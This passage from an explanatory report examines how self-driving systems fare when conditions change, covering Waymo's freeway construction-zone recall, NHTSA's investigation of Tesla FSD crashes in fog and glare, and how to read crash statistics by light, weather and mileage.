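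The public record doesn't show whether the June remedy failed. Seven cars entered closed lanes on one day in May, and the DMV cited three on Route 101 in November. If Waymo had driven four times as many freeway miles by then, the rate could have fallen a long way and still have been unacceptable to the regulator. Answering the question would require Waymo's mileage near construction zones, which is not public.

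The events also don't prove that a change of road type was the cause. Construction zones are unusual on any road. A system could handle freeways well in general but fail at closures because it has seen too few of them, or because a planned closure makes its map wrong. The second kind of failure would resemble that of the planners in the NAVSIM experiments that relied on a remembered street layout, but the recall filing doesn't specify how much the cars relied on their maps.

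Waymo's decision to pause everywhere also shows a drawback of sharing one system among cities. What the cars learn in Phoenix can help in Miami, but a defect can spread the same way, so the recall covered every car capable of driverless freeway driving. An operator that trained a separate model for each city could confine a fault to one city, but would lose the benefit of shared data.

### Glare, fog and dust

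The most detailed official investigation of a driving system in changed conditions concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD). NHTSA opened it on October 17, 2024, after Tesla reported four crashes in poor visibility with FSD in use. When the agency closed the first phase on March 18, 2026, it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026).

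Until mid-2021, Tesla's cars combined cameras with radar. Tesla then switched to cameras alone and added software to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. NHTSA found that, in the crashes it reviewed, this software either missed common conditions that impaired the cameras or warned the driver only immediately before the crash. In further crashes found in Tesla's responses, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

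The investigators are therefore focusing less on how well FSD drives in fog than on whether it detects when it can't. The ACDC tests exposed the same weakness in a network's confidence scores. The consequences on the road depend on the driver, because someone who trusts the system in clear weather may not realise that it has stopped detecting the car ahead.

Tesla began developing an update to the detection software on June 28, 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from November 2023. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. As of March, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

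The agency then upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, the stage before it closes a case or seeks a recall. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent on July 2, NHTSA asked Tesla, among other things, how far the sensors can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and direct sunlight. It also asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considered particularly relevant to the limits of a camera-only system.

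Tesla's answers were due on August 12. NHTSA extended the deadline to September 23 for eight of the questions, including those on photon counting, the radar document and the details of each crash, according to its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). The investigation was still open in early December 2026 and had not led to a recall.

The investigation leaves out some of the conditions that matter most here. NHTSA counts visibility as reduced only when the car can't clear the cause, and notes that headlights may deal with ordinary darkness and wipers with ordinary rain. That is a sensible way to define a defect, but it excludes an ordinary night crash unless something else, such as glare from another car's lights, impaired the cameras. Darkness was the hardest condition in the ACDC tests, even for networks with modern pretrained features.

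These nine crashes also can't be used to calculate a crash rate. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling kept it from identifying crashes uniformly, and the agency thinks this may have led to under-reporting. It is also unclear whether removing radar caused the crashes, because nobody has compared cars with and without it in the same conditions. The case for radar is that fog barely disturbs its signal and that it might have detected the vehicles ahead that FSD missed.

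### Crash statistics by light and weather

To find out whether automated cars do worse in some conditions, researchers would ideally divide crashes by miles driven in each condition. Without mileage data, they need another design. In 2024, Mohamed Abdel-Aty and Shengxuan Ding published a matched case-control analysis of automated and human-driven vehicles in *Nature Communications*. Doctors use this design for rare diseases, comparing how common an exposure was among people with the disease and among similar people without it. Abdel-Aty and Ding treated 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance as cases and 35,113 crashes of human-driven vehicles as controls. They matched crashes with similar circumstances and compared how often conditions such as dusk or turning appeared in each group.

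According to one study, cars with automated driving were less likely to crash than human-driven ones in most comparable scenarios. But their odds of crashing were 5.25 times as high as those of human-driven cars at dawn or dusk, and 1.98 times as high in turns.

The numbers are odds ratios. Suppose 10 of 100 automated crashes happened at dawn or dusk, against 20 of 1,000 human ones. The odds are 10 to 90 for the automated cars and 20 to 980 for the human drivers, and dividing one by the other gives 5.4. No miles enter the calculation. But the number of crashes in a condition is the crash rate there times the miles driven there, so the ratio splits into two parts:

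odds ratio = R × M.

R is the ratio of automated cars' crash rate per mile at dusk to their rate by day, divided by the same ratio for human drivers. M is the ratio of dusk miles to day miles for automated cars, divided by the same ratio for human drivers. If automated cars did 10% of their miles at dawn and dusk and human drivers did 5%, M would be 2.1. Dividing the odds ratio of 5.25 by M would then give an R of 2.5. For the difference in mileage to explain the whole result, the human share would have to be about 2%, which seems too low when many people commute at those hours. The dusk finding may therefore reflect a real weakness, but the data can't show how large it is.

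An automated car can have an R of 5 and still be safer than a human driver at dusk. If human drivers had 10 crashes per million miles at both times, and automated cars had 1 by day and 5 at dusk, R would be 5 and the automated cars would still crash half as often. R is useful for studying transfer because it measures how much a system's performance drops when the light changes, but the comparison with a human driver matters more to a passenger choosing a taxi at dusk.

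Later studies compare the crash rates per mile of driverless cars and human drivers in the cities where driverless cars operate. In 2024, Chen, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo published *Dynamic Benchmarks*, which adjusts the human crash rates for where in a county Waymo's cars drive. The study used more than 20 million driverless miles. In San Francisco, the adjustment raised the human crash rate by 10% to 47%, depending on crash severity, because Waymo drives more on streets where crashes are common. In the county around Phoenix, it raised the rate by 12% to 20%. In Los Angeles, the effect ranged from a 7% reduction to a 34% increase.

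At the top of that range, a fleet that matched the uncorrected San Francisco average would have had about 32% fewer crashes than people driving the same streets. So a comparison between two cities can mislead if it ignores which streets the cars use. Correcting for time of day changed the San Francisco figures less, with effects ranging from a 2% reduction to a 16% increase. The team lacked the data to make this correction for the other counties.

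In 2025, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, also at Waymo, compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities and on similar roads. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections (95% interval 87% to 99%), and none of the 11 crash types was significantly more common for them than for human drivers. This result and the earlier one on turning seem to conflict, since many turns happen at intersections, but they could both be correct because the 2024 analysis pooled several companies' cars, covered an earlier period and didn't measure miles. The newer figures are the better guide to how safe Waymo's cars were in those cities. They don't divide crashes by light or weather, so they don't show whether the benefit shrinks in the rain.

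Even an operator that published such a breakdown would need many miles in each condition to establish its safety there. Suppose human drivers have roughly four injury crashes per million miles. If a fleet drives n million miles in snow without an injury crash, the upper end of the 95% confidence range for its rate is about 3/n per million miles. After 50,000 crash-free miles, that limit is 60 per million, or 15 times the human rate. The fleet would need 750,000 miles without an injury crash to show that it does as well as human drivers. Waymo's tens of thousands of miles in snow can therefore train its system but can't establish its safety there, so it also needs simulation and closed courses.

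Public records are also incomplete. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described an investigation that linked three more deaths to crashes in which one of Tesla's systems was reportedly in use, and noted that redactions in the federal records limit what the public can learn. In July, NHTSA asked Tesla for its total miles by month, vehicle model and driving mode, which would give an overall crash rate for FSD but not a rate for fog or glare.

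The operators could supply the missing figures. Waymo's cars already record road and weather conditions, and the company publishes its total miles. If it also published miles and crashes by hour, weather and road type for each city, with the dates of major software and sensor changes, outside researchers could measure how much the cars' performance falls when conditions change.
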